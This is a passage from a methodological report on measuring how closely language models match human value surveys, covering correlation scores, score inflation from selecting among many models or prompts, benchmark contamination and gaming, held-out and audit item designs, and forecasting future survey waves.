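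Newer models have the same tendency. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 47 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and 68 questions about work. The typical model's answers had an average correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.22 in the full human sample. None of the newest releases was clearly closer overall to the human data than its predecessors. Their earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), found that neither telling models to avoid bias nor showing them real people's sets of answers closed the gap.

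Drawing answers at random can restore variety to single items, but it weakens the correlations between them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 models that, like Jev, return probabilities. Drawing each answer at random from these probabilities, instead of rounding the model's average answer, raised every model's item score and lowered its correlation score. For Jev, the item score rose from 0.77 to 0.91, while the correlation score fell from 0.66 to 0.35. A developer who used the item score to choose between these settings would pick the one that matches the joint pattern of answers less well.

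### Adding correlations to the score

A score that included correlations would detect some shortcuts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew answers at random from the human percentages for each item, as a model could if it had memorized a published table. These answers scored 0.99 on items and 0.00 on correlations.

The choice of measure would matter, though, because their correlation score compares only the pattern and doesn't penalize answers that are too strongly connected. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count a structure tidier than the human one as a failure. It cites *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026), which compared 28 models with the General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions.

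Developers could also target correlations directly, because the World Values Survey publishes individual respondents' answers as well as national percentages. Matching them doesn't require a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that generates random answers with roughly the right percentages and correlations, to 163 employees whose profiles the models hadn't seen. It scored 0.824 on a combined measure of items, correlations and other properties, about the same as the best language model's 0.813. The formula gives no advice and makes no decisions, so a good match on both answers and correlations can't by itself be evidence of values that guide conduct.

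Correlations are probably more useful as a separate check than as part of the score. Huang and colleagues never trained their models to raise alpha, so its improvement is evidence that the models learned how answers correlate. The improvement would be weaker evidence if they had tuned the models on alpha.

How much the joint match matters also depends on the purpose. Anyone simulating a population needs it, because real people's answers to different questions are correlated. A chatbot's default answers are more like those of one person, and one person's answers have no correlation matrix, but we can check whether anybody holds that combination of views. Suppose a population has three equal groups, each of which says no to a different one of three questions and yes to the other two. Two thirds of people then say yes to each question. A chatbot that always says yes matches each question as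 well as any fixed answer could, but nobody in the population agrees with it on all three.

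## Choosing models and settings by their survey score

A team can raise the survey match score it reports without training on survey answers, by scoring many models, or one model under many settings, and reporting the best result. Part of the top candidate's lead is then due to luck, and that part grows with the number of candidates.

### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose that a team tests ten models that all match Kenyan survey answers equally well. Each measured score equals their shared true value plus normally distributed noise. A single score has a 93.3 percent chance of landing less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The chance that all ten do so is

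0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Half the time, then, at least one model's score beats its true value by more than 1.5 standard deviations. On average, the best score of ten beats the true value by 1.54 standard deviations, and the best of a hundred by 2.51. The last column of the table shows the effect on a Wasserstein distance if every model's true value is 0.100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.010. Lower distances are better, so good luck lowers the measured distance.

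| Candidates | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.068 |

Cao and colleagues' training reduced Llama3-8B-Instruct's distance by 0.069. With the noise assumed here, picking the best-scoring of a hundred models with the same true distance would produce an apparent reduction more than a third as large.

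In practice, candidates are rarely independent. For example, two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in one training run) tend to get lucky on the same questions. If the noise in every pair of candidates correlates at 0.5, the average lead is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), so the best of ten scores only 1.09 standard deviations too high.

Candidates also differ in quality, so the highest-scoring model is usually better than average as well as luckier. In the earlier example, where true values and noise both had a variance of 1, the best of ten scores is on average 2.18 points above the mean, and half of that lead reflects a higher true value. A team is therefore right to pick the highest-scoring model, but it would be a mistake to report that score as an estimate of the model's quality.

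Scoring the winner again removes the luck that helped it win if the noise in the second test is independent of the noise in the first. Rerunning the same questionnaire is enough when the luck came from the model's random word choice, but the team needs new questions when it came from the questions themselves.

### What a team can choose

Most teams make many such choices without thinking of them as selection. Combining six checkpoints, five prompt wordings and four levels of randomness in word choice gives 120 candidates. In Libovický's tests, one model's error was more than eight times larger under one setting than another.

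A team can also choose what to report, for example by dropping questions that the model often refuses or showing results only for some countries. A report of GPT-4o's results with cultural prompting that included Jordan but left out Finland would show a large gain and hide a large loss. The model is the same whichever countries are reported. A team may have good reasons for leaving out a question or a country, but they are convincing only if it settled on them before seeing the scores.

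### KorNAT and the Korean rankings

The amount of this selection depends on whether anyone competes on survey scores. South Korea has the clearest example of a public ranking that includes these scores.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *KorNAT*, built a test of how well a model reflects Korean opinion. They collected keywords from news articles and reports on social conflict, had GPT-3.5-Turbo draft questions about them, and hired people to revise the drafts. They surveyed 6,174 Koreans on 4,000 questions, collecting an average of 219 answers per question, and weighted the answers to resemble the population.

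People chose among five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model's score on a question is the share of Koreans who gave the same answer. For a version called aggregated social value alignment (A-SVA), Lee and colleagues first merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options. Because Koreans disagree, the highest possible average is 0.626, and a model can reach it only by giving the most common answer every time. Like the PPO reward in the earlier training studies, this score favors a model that never gives a minority answer.

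Lee and colleagues tested seven models with five wordings of the prompt and published the averages and standard deviations, which makes it possible to estimate how much choosing the best wording would have raised a model's score. Claude-1 came fifth, with an average of 0.407 and a standard deviation of 0.037. If its developer had tried ten wordings and reported the best, the expected score would have been about 0.46, ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.435) and GPT-4 (0.448). Google's PaLM-2, first with 0.532, would have gained almost nothing, because its answers hardly depended on the wording. A lucky wording would probably score well again on the same questions, so repeating the test would not show that the wording had been selected.

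The choice of formula mattered even more. In another version of the score, "neutral" is the only right answer whenever neither side has a majority. HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver trained on a large amount of Korean text, came first of the seven by this version and second to last by A-SVA. PaLM-2 fell from first by A-SVA to second to last by this version. Lee and colleagues also left refusals out of the scores. GPT-4 declined to answer about 14 percent of the questions, so its score is based on a somewhat different set of questions from PaLM-2's.

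Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo how a Korean would respond raised its A-SVA score from 0.435 to 0.503. But asking how an American would respond raised it to 0.486, three quarters of the gain. As when Cao and colleagues swapped country names, much of the improvement had little to do with which country the prompt named. GPT-4, however, scored 0.528 when the prompt named Korea and only 0.455 when it named the United States.

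The score also appears to track something Koreans care about. Lee and colleagues showed people pairs of answers, with reasons, from PaLM-2 and Llama-2, the models with the highest and lowest A-SVA scores. Most people preferred PaLM-2's answer on 94 of 100 questions. The comparison used KorNAT's own questions and the two models with the largest gap in scores, so it doesn't show that people would prefer a model with a slightly higher score, or that they would still prefer the higher scorer if developers tuned their models on the test.

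*Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) includes KorNAT in a public ranking of Korean language models. KorNAT's social-value questions, scored by A-SVA, are one of nine tasks, which also include mathematics and following instructions. If all nine count equally, raising a model's A-SVA score by 0.08, as happened with GPT-4 when the prompt named Korea, would add only 0.9 points out of 100 to the total. The social-value scores had little or slightly negative correlation with scores on the other tasks, so improving a model on those tasks is unlikely to raise its social-value score.

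Kim and colleagues keep the test data private to prevent leaks. This may not fully protect it, because Lee and colleagues had announced that the KorNAT data would appear on AI-Hub, a Korean government data portal.

### A national program with money at stake

The Korean government also runs a contest in which benchmark scores help decide who receives computing power. In August 2026, four teams competed in the second round of its project to develop independent Korean foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Benchmarks counted for 40 of 100 points, experts' judgments for 35 and users' ratings for 25 (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). The ministry dropped one team, Motif Technologies, and increased its support for the other three from 768 to about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips (Asia Business Daily, 2026, *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark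 but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*).

The published criteria don't show that such a program rewards models for matching Korean values. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an international index of abilities such as coding and scientific reasoning. The other 15 came from a test by the National Information Society Agency, which also supported the creation of KorNAT. That test covered mathematics, general knowledge, long texts, carrying out tasks, Korean, reliability, safety and "social safety". Questions like KorNAT's could be part of one of these areas, but they aren't listed. If survey values made up a whole area and all eight areas counted equally, they would be worth less than two of the 100 points, which is smaller than the 3.2-point gap between Motif and the team above it.

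Developers therefore seem to compete little over survey values at present. Other countries' programs may differ, but in Korea a developer would gain much more from improving a model's coding or its Korean. Selection is more likely in research on survey match itself, where a new method has to beat earlier ones and its authors choose the prompts, checkpoints and countries.

The contest does suggest what could happen if survey values mattered more. Motif had the highest benchmark score of the four, but experts, heads of AI start-ups and members of the public all rated it last. Motif objects that raters who knew the companies' names may have favored famous ones. Seo (2026), in the Korean-language article *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, cites industry sources who said a US data company had offered the teams data and methods for raising particular benchmark scores. There is no evidence that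 any team used them. The ministry said the organization behind the international index had found no sign of systematic memorization or overfitting. People in the industry replied that nobody can tell from a model's output alone how a company trained it.

### Evidence from other leaderboards

The best evidence on how strong competition affects scores comes from tests of other abilities, so it applies to value surveys only by analogy.

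Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high.

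In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model with that gain would win about 64 percent of votes against a model that previously had the same score. Some of the gain could come from real differences between versions, but submitting identical copies of a model also produced a higher top score. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose own models compete in the Arena. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit private tests to about three versions at a time.

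A rule like that would be hard to apply to value surveys. A company needs the Arena's cooperation to collect votes, so the Arena has a record of every version tested, but anyone can download World Values Survey data and score a thousand versions of a model without creating an outside record.

Speech recognition provides an example of a model habit that only helps on the test. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven open models on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings with official transcripts. The transcripts contain mistakes. For example, many leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". A model that transcribes the audio accurately should differ from the official transcript in these places, which counts as an error.

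The six models with the lowest error rates, from 5.4 to 5.8 percent, repeated 18 to 30 percent of the transcripts' mistakes. Models with error rates of 6.5 percent or more repeated at most 10 percent. About 3 percent of the words in the transcripts are part of such a mistake, so repeating an extra fifth of these mistakes would lower the measured error rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points, which is most of the gap between 5.8 and 6.5 percent.

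The models could still transcribe correctly. Many repeated far fewer of the mistakes when a generic synthetic voice read the same words. This repetition also often decreased with new speakers from the same parliament, and with several models it nearly disappeared when Lebryk and colleagues added a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a recording. The models apparently responded to cues in the sound that marked a clip as part of the benchmark.

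Lebryk and colleagues can't say how the habit arose, but they mention leaked data, memorization and choosing models by benchmark score as possible causes. The finding makes it more plausible that a model could learn a narrow habit for value surveys too, although it doesn't show that any model has done so.

Leaked test questions can have an even larger effect. *Benchleaking* here means that a benchmark's test items are in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests four base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models went on to produce other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any answer options or context, and the reference answer all matched.

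Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a typing error. It also reproduced 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost 1.3, 1.5 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them.

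None of the 20 benchmarks was a value survey. But researchers who tune models on survey answers often start from base models, and leaked material in a base model can carry over to the tuned one.

### A small advantage on average

These cases might suggest that scores on popular benchmarks are generally worthless. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found much less distortion. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, by assuming that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

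score = σ(α · (C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the available points.

Ho and colleagues looked for gaming by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published a result with those on which none had, since developers have a reason to optimize for benchmarks they advertise. They estimated each model's capability from each set, using only benchmarks created since 2024 so that the sets were similarly difficult. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, which is roughly a fifth of a year of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced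 differences of about that size, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37.

The analysis by Ho and colleagues helps put the more dramatic examples in perspective, though it would not have caught all of them. It averaged over many models, so one heavily contaminated model would barely change the result. It also tried to exclude models heavily optimized for a particular benchmark, and a developer's published score is only a rough sign that the developer tuned for that test. The November results are consistent with the analysis, since two of the four base models lost very little. Even when distortion is small for most models, it can still determine which model ranks first, because choosing the highest score tends to select the models with the most distortion.

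### When the answers are published percentages

An exam-style benchmark is contaminated when the training data contain its questions or their correct answers. A value survey has no correct answers, so the equivalent of an answer key is a published table with the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. These tables are on the web, and so are news stories that report the same results in words, such as "most Jordanians say that religion is very important in their lives".

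Contamination of this kind is therefore a matter of degree. A filter that removes exact copies of a questionnaire from the training data would leave the news stories in. A rough idea of what most people think is enough to get a high score on a measure like KorNAT's, because only the most common answer matters. Memorizing a survey also can't be sharply separated from knowing about a country, since people learn about countries partly from surveys.

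How much memorization matters depends on how the model is used. A model that has memorized the Kenyan results can repeat them when a prompt asks how Kenyans would answer. That is fine for looking up the old survey, but it makes the model seem better at forecasting new polls than it is. Memorized Kenyan results should matter less for the model's default answers, because nothing in a default prompt points to Kenya.

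Selection makes the problem worse even if nobody intends it. If ten base models have equally good knowledge of Kenya and one happened to be trained on the survey tables, that model will probably be selected. Unlike an advantage from random noise, its advantage won't go away when the team repeats the test with the same questions.

Reproducing a question word for word shows that a model has seen the questionnaire, but not that it knows the results. A better test would be whether a forecast's error stays clearly below the human sampling floor over many questions. If it does, the forecast has almost certainly drawn on the sample itself, through memorization, tuning or selection.

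A second test, modeled on the speech-recognition study, could check whether a model reproduces mistakes in the published results. Suppose one country's results gave too much weight to city residents and the survey's organizers later corrected them. A model that matched the faulty figures better than the corrected ones would probably have memorized the original table. Researchers could also compare how well a model predicts results published before and after its training data ends, allowing for real changes in opinion.

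Some results from earlier sections suggest that models don't simply look up the tables. GPT-5.4 misjudged trust in institutions in India and China, although the survey's results for both countries were public. Before training, Llama3-8B-Instruct did barely better with the right country's name in the prompt than with a wrong one. A model that had memorized the tables and could use them should have done much better. This evidence is only indirect, because neither study was designed to detect memorization, and a model may have memorized a table but not use it in response to a particular prompt.

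## Whether held-out survey items keep the score useful

Researchers who tune a model on survey answers usually keep some questions out of the training data and test the model on those. A better match on these held-out items can come from knowledge of the population, but also from a general habit of answering surveys or from knowing which answers tend to go together. Which explanations remain possible depends on how much the test differs from the training data.

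### How far a test is from the training data

The table orders the common tests roughly by that distance.

| Test | What a gain counts against | What could still produce the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Other items in the same survey | Memorized answers to the training items | Answers to closely related training items |
| Other topics in the same survey | Copying from close relatives | Habits that suit one organization's questionnaires |
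| Another organization's survey | Habits tied to one survey | General skill at predicting how groups answer surveys |
| A test built on another theory of values | Dependence on one set of questions | General traits of a country that both tests pick up, or a grader's quirks |
| A later wave of the same survey | Memorized results, if training ended before their release | Slow change, which lets old answers predict new ones |

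Randomly splitting the questions in one survey is the easiest way to hold out items, but it gives the weakest test because surveys contain many nearly identical questions. Pew, for example, asked Americans how well the designers of AI programs take into account the views of Asian adults, and asked the same about Hispanic adults. Among White respondents, 50.7 percent were unsure about the first group and 50.5 percent about the second, and the other answers were also similar. Using the answers about Asian adults to predict those about Hispanic adults would give an error of 0.086 on Meister and colleagues' measure, on which GPT-4's best error was 0.229. If a random split puts one of these questions in the training data and the other in the test, a model can do well by copying.

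Correlations between countries' answers have a similar effect. Suppose that two questions' national averages correlate at r = 0.9 across countries. Using a country's answer to the first question to predict its answer to the second leaves a typical error of

√(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44

times the error from guessing the world average for every country. One related training question is thus enough to remove 56 percent of the error. With a correlation of 0.5, it would remove only 13 percent.

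Because answers to related survey questions are correlated, the number of held-out items is a poor guide to how hard a test is. Holding out whole families of related questions is better than picking questions at random.

### From Pew's questions to another survey

Suh and colleagues made a harder test with SubPOP, a dataset of survey questions and how groups within the United States answered them. They trained adapters on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Each prompt named one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or people living in the South, and the model learned to match that group's distribution of answers.

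The test sets were about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions from Pew surveys outside the training data and 133 questions from NORC's 2022 General Social Survey. NORC recruits respondents and adjusts results differently from Pew, so the second set tests whether the gain depends on Pew's methods.

A natural way to express the gain is relative to the human sampling floor:

share of gap closed = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before − floor).

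For Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA, this is (0.138 − 0.094) / (0.138 − 0.031), or 41 percent. On the General Social Survey it is (0.160 − 0.096) / (0.160 − 0.033), or 50 percent. The other models gave similar results:

| Model | OpinionQA, before and after | Gap closed | General Social Survey, before and after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 47% | 0.206 → 0.121 | 49% |
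| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 → 0.102 | 49% | 0.196 → 0.113 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 47% | 0.187 → 0.115 | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 41% | 0.160 → 0.096 | 50% |

The gain carried over fully to the other organization's survey, which memorizing the answers to Pew's questions can't explain. The models may have seen General Social Survey results in their original training, but the untuned versions had the same advantage. At most, tuning could have made the models better at using what they had already memorized.

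Suh and colleagues looked for held-out questions identical to training questions by comparing embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning, but this search may miss questions that are closely related. They describe the check for OpinionQA but not for the General Social Survey. They also put the five most similar training questions, with their answers, into the prompt of an untuned Llama-3-70B. Its distance rose from 0.138 to 0.166 on OpinionQA and from 0.160 to 0.182 on the General Social Survey, so showing the model related answers wasn't enough to improve its predictions. However, the researchers suspect that the prompt's format was partly responsible. A fairer comparison would use a simple statistical formula, without a language model, to predict each held-out answer from related training answers.

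The gain varied by topic. For the three smaller models, training cut the distance by 54 to 67 percent on Pew's survey about trust in science but by only 24 to 30 percent on its survey about guns, which was not the main topic of any training survey. Sharing a topic with the training data didn't guarantee a large gain, since the cut was 31 to 39 percent on gender and leadership, the topic of one training survey.

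Some of the improvement probably has little to do with particular groups. A random quarter of the training questions produced 72 to 78 percent of the full gain in the same three models, as one would expect if they first learned general habits such as spreading probability over several answers. The chatbot version of Llama-2-7B, for example, started at 0.308 on OpinionQA because it put most of its probability on a single answer letter. That is far worse than the 0.178 from giving every option equal probability. Training brought it down to 0.109, closing 72 percent of the gap. The base version closed only 47 percent but ended slightly closer, at 0.106. A model can therefore close a large share of the gap just because it started badly, so the final distance matters too.

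The models also learned to distinguish groups. Suh and colleagues named one education level in the prompt and compared the predictions with the answers of people at another level. With the tuned Llama-2-7B, the error tended to grow with the difference in education, much as disagreement between the people themselves does. The untuned model did not show this pattern. The training data covered only two of the six education levels, so the model had learned something about how education relates to opinion. For age groups, none of which were in the training data, it closed 45 percent of the gap on average, almost as much as for the 22 training groups. These results are more encouraging than those of Cao and colleagues, where most of the gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. But the comparison of education levels doesn't show how much of the gain was specific to the right group.

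SubPOP is good evidence that survey tuning can improve forecasts for new questions. Suh and colleagues suggest that survey designers could use a tuned model to test a draft questionnaire before paying for interviews. The results are much weaker evidence about the model's own values, because every prompt named a group. Adding held-out questions of the same kind wouldn't make that evidence stronger.

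### Another theory of values

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used one survey for training and a different theory of culture for the test. For training, they used the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries from the 2017–2022 round of the Integrated Values Surveys. They kept only questions about how people ought to behave or what they should aim for, not those about facts or personal habits. Three language models then turned each person's answers into requests for advice, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they wouldn't. The full dataset has about 500,000 examples.

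The researchers trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using direct preference optimization with 17,000 to 19,000 examples per country. They tested the models against GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that describes cultures on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and the acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, such as whether to apply for a promotion in competition with coworkers. GPT-5 Mini graded each answer from 1 to 7, and the error was the average gap between the model's nine mean grades and its country's nine GLOBE scores.

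The error fell in all five countries, by between 15.7 percent in Japan and 27.7 percent in India, where it went from 1.304 to 0.943. Training on 5,000 examples based on invented Indian personas reduced the error by 7 percent, while the same number based on survey answers reduced it by 18 percent, so the gain didn't come from the method of generating examples alone. Training didn't reduce general knowledge. The Brazilian model scored 63.2 percent on a broad exam-style test before training and 63.7 percent after.

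One of the comparisons used a prompt that listed the country's nine GLOBE scores, which are also the test's target. This prompt often did no better than a neutral one. Access to the target scores is therefore not enough to do well on the test, which makes memorized GLOBE results an unlikely explanation for the gain. However, the prompt is a weak baseline. A small model may be unable to apply an assertiveness score of 4 out of 7 to advice on a promotion, and a larger model or a prompt with concrete examples might do much better.

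A more serious doubt is whether each model learned about its own country. The five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from each other by 0.494 on average, but the five tuned models differ by only 0.089, or 18 percent as much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training method, since training models to imitate the preferred replies directly retained up to 30 percent of the difference between countries.

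These figures limit how much of the gain can be specific to one country. Using another country's model in place of India's can't change the error for India by more than the distance between the two models. If that distance is near the average of 0.089, the other country's model would still deliver at least three quarters of India's improvement of 0.361. Much of the gain may therefore come from a shift that suited all five countries. Testing every model on every country would show whether it does.

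The grader, GPT-5 Mini, is another weak point because it was also one of the three models that wrote the training examples. It can't simply have favored the tuned models' answers, since higher grades would have helped on some dimensions and hurt on others. But it may find values more easily in text that resembles its own. Its grades agreed closely with those of two stronger models, one of which had also helped write the training data. The researchers didn't check the grades against human grades and relied on the benchmark's creators for that.

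They asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of answers and choose the one more typical of their country's values. The 104 people who compared the tuned models with the original chose the tuned model's answer with a probability of 0.66. The probability was 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan, but only 0.58 in Brazil, where it wasn't significantly better than chance. The other 72 people, in India and Brazil, compared the tuned models with models trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They chose the tuned model's answer with a probability of 0.57, which wasn't significantly better than chance overall.

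The judges saw only prompts from the 36 on which the two models' grades differed most. This is a sensible way to test whether people notice the differences the grader detects, but the average user would notice less. The judges in India and Brazil were also mostly young men, whose view of what is typical may differ from other people's.

PLURAL's test is further from its training survey than SubPOP's, because it changes the respondents, the theory and the kind of answer the model gives. But PLURAL's training examples were already requests for advice, so it shows that survey answers can guide advice once someone has rewritten them as advice. It doesn't show whether a model tuned to pick numbered options will give different advice, which requires a separate test of conduct.

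### What 133 questions can support

The precision of a held-out score depends on how much the results vary from question to question. Suppose that the difference between two models' distances has a standard deviation of 0.06 across questions. If the 133 questions were independent, the average difference would have a 95 percent margin of error of

1.96 · 0.06 / √133 = 0.010.

But the questions aren't independent. On Suh and colleagues' plot of question meanings, the General Social Survey items form small clusters. If there were 19 clusters of seven questions, and results within a cluster correlated at 0.3, the variance of the average would be larger by a factor of

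1 + (7 − 1) · 0.3 = 2.8.

The 133 questions would then be worth about 48 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 0.017.

With that margin, Llama-3-70B's improvement of 0.064 is clearly real. Its lead of 0.017 over the tuned Llama-2-13B is borderline, and the gap of 0.002 between Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B is too small to distinguish from noise. Testing all 22 groups gives 2,926 results but doesn't solve the problem, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to get it wrong for every group.

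A set of 133 questions is enough to show that a training method works, but it is too small to rank models with similar scores and far too small to choose among hundreds of checkpoints and prompts.

### Using the same held-out items again

A held-out item keeps its value only while nobody uses its results to make decisions. Suppose that a team fixes k models in advance and scores each from 0 to 1 on n independent items. Standard probability theory then guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that every measured average is within

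√( ln(40k) / (2n) )

of its true value. For 133 items, this is 0.118 for one model and 0.177 for a hundred. The guarantee covers the worst case, so real errors are usually much smaller. The number of models enters only through its logarithm, and testing a hundred models therefore makes the bound just 50 percent wider.

This no longer holds once the team designs new models in light of earlier scores. The error can then grow much faster, in proportion to √(k/n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine learning competitions that shows why. In a version for surveys, a model must pick the more common of two answers to each of 133 questions. An attacker submits 101 sets of random guesses, the best of which would score about 61 percent by luck. The attacker then reverses every set that scored below half and takes a majority vote of all 101 sets on each question.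 The combined answers would score about 76 percent on the test but only 50 percent on new questions. With 10,000 test questions, the same attack would reach only about 53 percent on the test.

A researcher who tries a change to the prompt, keeps it if the held-out score improves, and repeats this a hundred times is fitting the prompt to the held-out items, even if unintentionally. This is less efficient than training a model on those items directly, but it still gradually turns them into training data.

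Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old one. The competitor then learns nothing from small, lucky gains. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a program that compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and the researcher can receive only a limited number of these noisy answers. A team can therefore ask a great many questions, as long as it rarely overfits.

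Both remedies work only if someone keeps the answers private. That isn't possible with public survey data, but a team can at least publish how many times it checked its model against the held-out items.

### Audit items from school testing

Schools have faced a similar problem for decades, because teachers under pressure to raise test scores can prepare pupils for a particular test. This causes score inflation, where scores rise more than pupils' learning does. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) explains how this happens even when nobody cheats.

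A test covers a small sample of a subject. Before anyone teaches to the test, pupils who do well on the tested topics usually do well on the others, so the sample is enough to judge their knowledge of the subject. Pressure to raise the score can break that link, because pupils may then improve on the tested topics without improving on the others. Tuning a model to match a survey can similarly break the link between its survey answers and its other values.

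Teachers can raise scores by spending more time on tested topics and less on others, which Koretz and Béguin call reallocation. Pupils do improve on those topics, but the total score overstates their knowledge of the subject. Coaching means teaching incidental features of the test. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem, for instance, usually have whole-number answers, so one test-preparation book told pupils to use the common ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Pupils can then get the right answer without understanding the theorem. A survey-tuned model might similarly match people only on the topics in the survey, or it might learn a habit such as choosing higher numbers, as Czolgowski and Iyasele's adapter seems to have done.

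The usual check is to compare the results with a second test that has no consequences for schools. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the first three years of New York's testing program, average eighth-grade mathematics scores rose nearly seven times as much as the state's scores on a national test over roughly the same period. It also cites a state where reading scores rose by three quarters of a standard deviation with no gain on the national test.

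But a second test may cover different content or use a different scale, and pupils may not try as hard on it. Koretz and Béguin therefore suggest placing audit items inside the main test. Some cover important content that the test normally leaves out, to detect reallocation. Others cover the usual content in an unfamiliar form, such as a Pythagorean question that needs a calculator, to detect coaching.

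Koretz and colleagues tested audit items in New York, where they already knew that scores were inflated. A difference in scores between ordinary and audit items could just mean that one set was harder, so they checked whether the difference was related to known signs of test preparation. One sign was having scored just below the passing mark the year before, since teachers have most to gain from coaching those pupils. The audit items worked as expected in many of the trials, but several trials found nothing. The researchers had few audit items per pupil and in some cases small samples, so they could easily have missed real inflation.

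Survey researchers have an easier task because they can give a model the same questions before and after tuning. For each ordinary item, they could write an audit version that reverses the scale or asks for a choice between two concrete situations instead of a number. People would have to answer the new versions too, since wording affects people as well as models.

Suppose tuning reduces the distance from 0.16 to 0.10 on the ordinary items and from 0.16 to 0.14 on the audit versions. Then only a third of the gain carries over to the audit versions, and the rest is probably coaching. If both distances fall to 0.10, a habit tied to the usual wording can't explain the gain. No published study of survey tuning appears to have used audit items this way.

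### Answers that nobody has seen yet

A model can't have memorized the answers to a survey wave conducted after its training ended, a guarantee that no split of old data can offer. But values change slowly, so the model may predict the new wave well only because it learned the results of the last one.

In the hypothetical item from earlier, 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent of people chose the four options. Suppose that in the next wave the figures are 10, 25, 40 and 25 percent, a noticeable change. Copying the old answers would still give a normalized Wasserstein distance of only 0.033, about the same as the human sampling floor in Suh and colleagues' study. A model with a distance of 0.06 would look excellent next to the 0.096 that the tuned Llama-3-70B achieved on the General Social Survey. But its forecast would be nearly twice as far off as last time's results. A useful way to express this is

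skill = 1 − (model's distance / distance from copying the last wave),

which here is 1 − 0.06/0.033, or about −0.8. Only a positive value shows that the model adds anything to the old table. Researchers could also check whether it predicts the direction in which answers moved. New questions are especially valuable, because they have no old answers to copy.

The World Values Survey isn't ready for such a test. In April 2026, its list of data files still ended with the seventh wave. The University of Michigan gives 2024 to 2026 as the planned period for the eighth wave, but Alexander's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the final report of a South African project funded in 2022, reports that the wave is expected to finish by the end of 2028. Interviewers in South Africa questioned 4,000 people in late 2024.

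Other surveys may provide answers sooner. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in one country in December 2025, with others following during 2026. The survey keeps the long-running questions and adds new ones, so it will allow both kinds of comparison. Preliminary data from the International Social Survey Programme's 2025 survey on work should be out in April 2027, and the full data that August.

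The protection ends gradually because survey results come out in stages. Fieldwork for the previous European wave started in September 2017, and the European Values Study released a first partial file in December 2018 and the final one in May 2022. National teams may also present results early, as the South African team did at a launch event. A team that wants a clean test should therefore publish its forecasts before any results appear and use a model whose training ended before then.

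### A protocol for a team that tunes on survey answers

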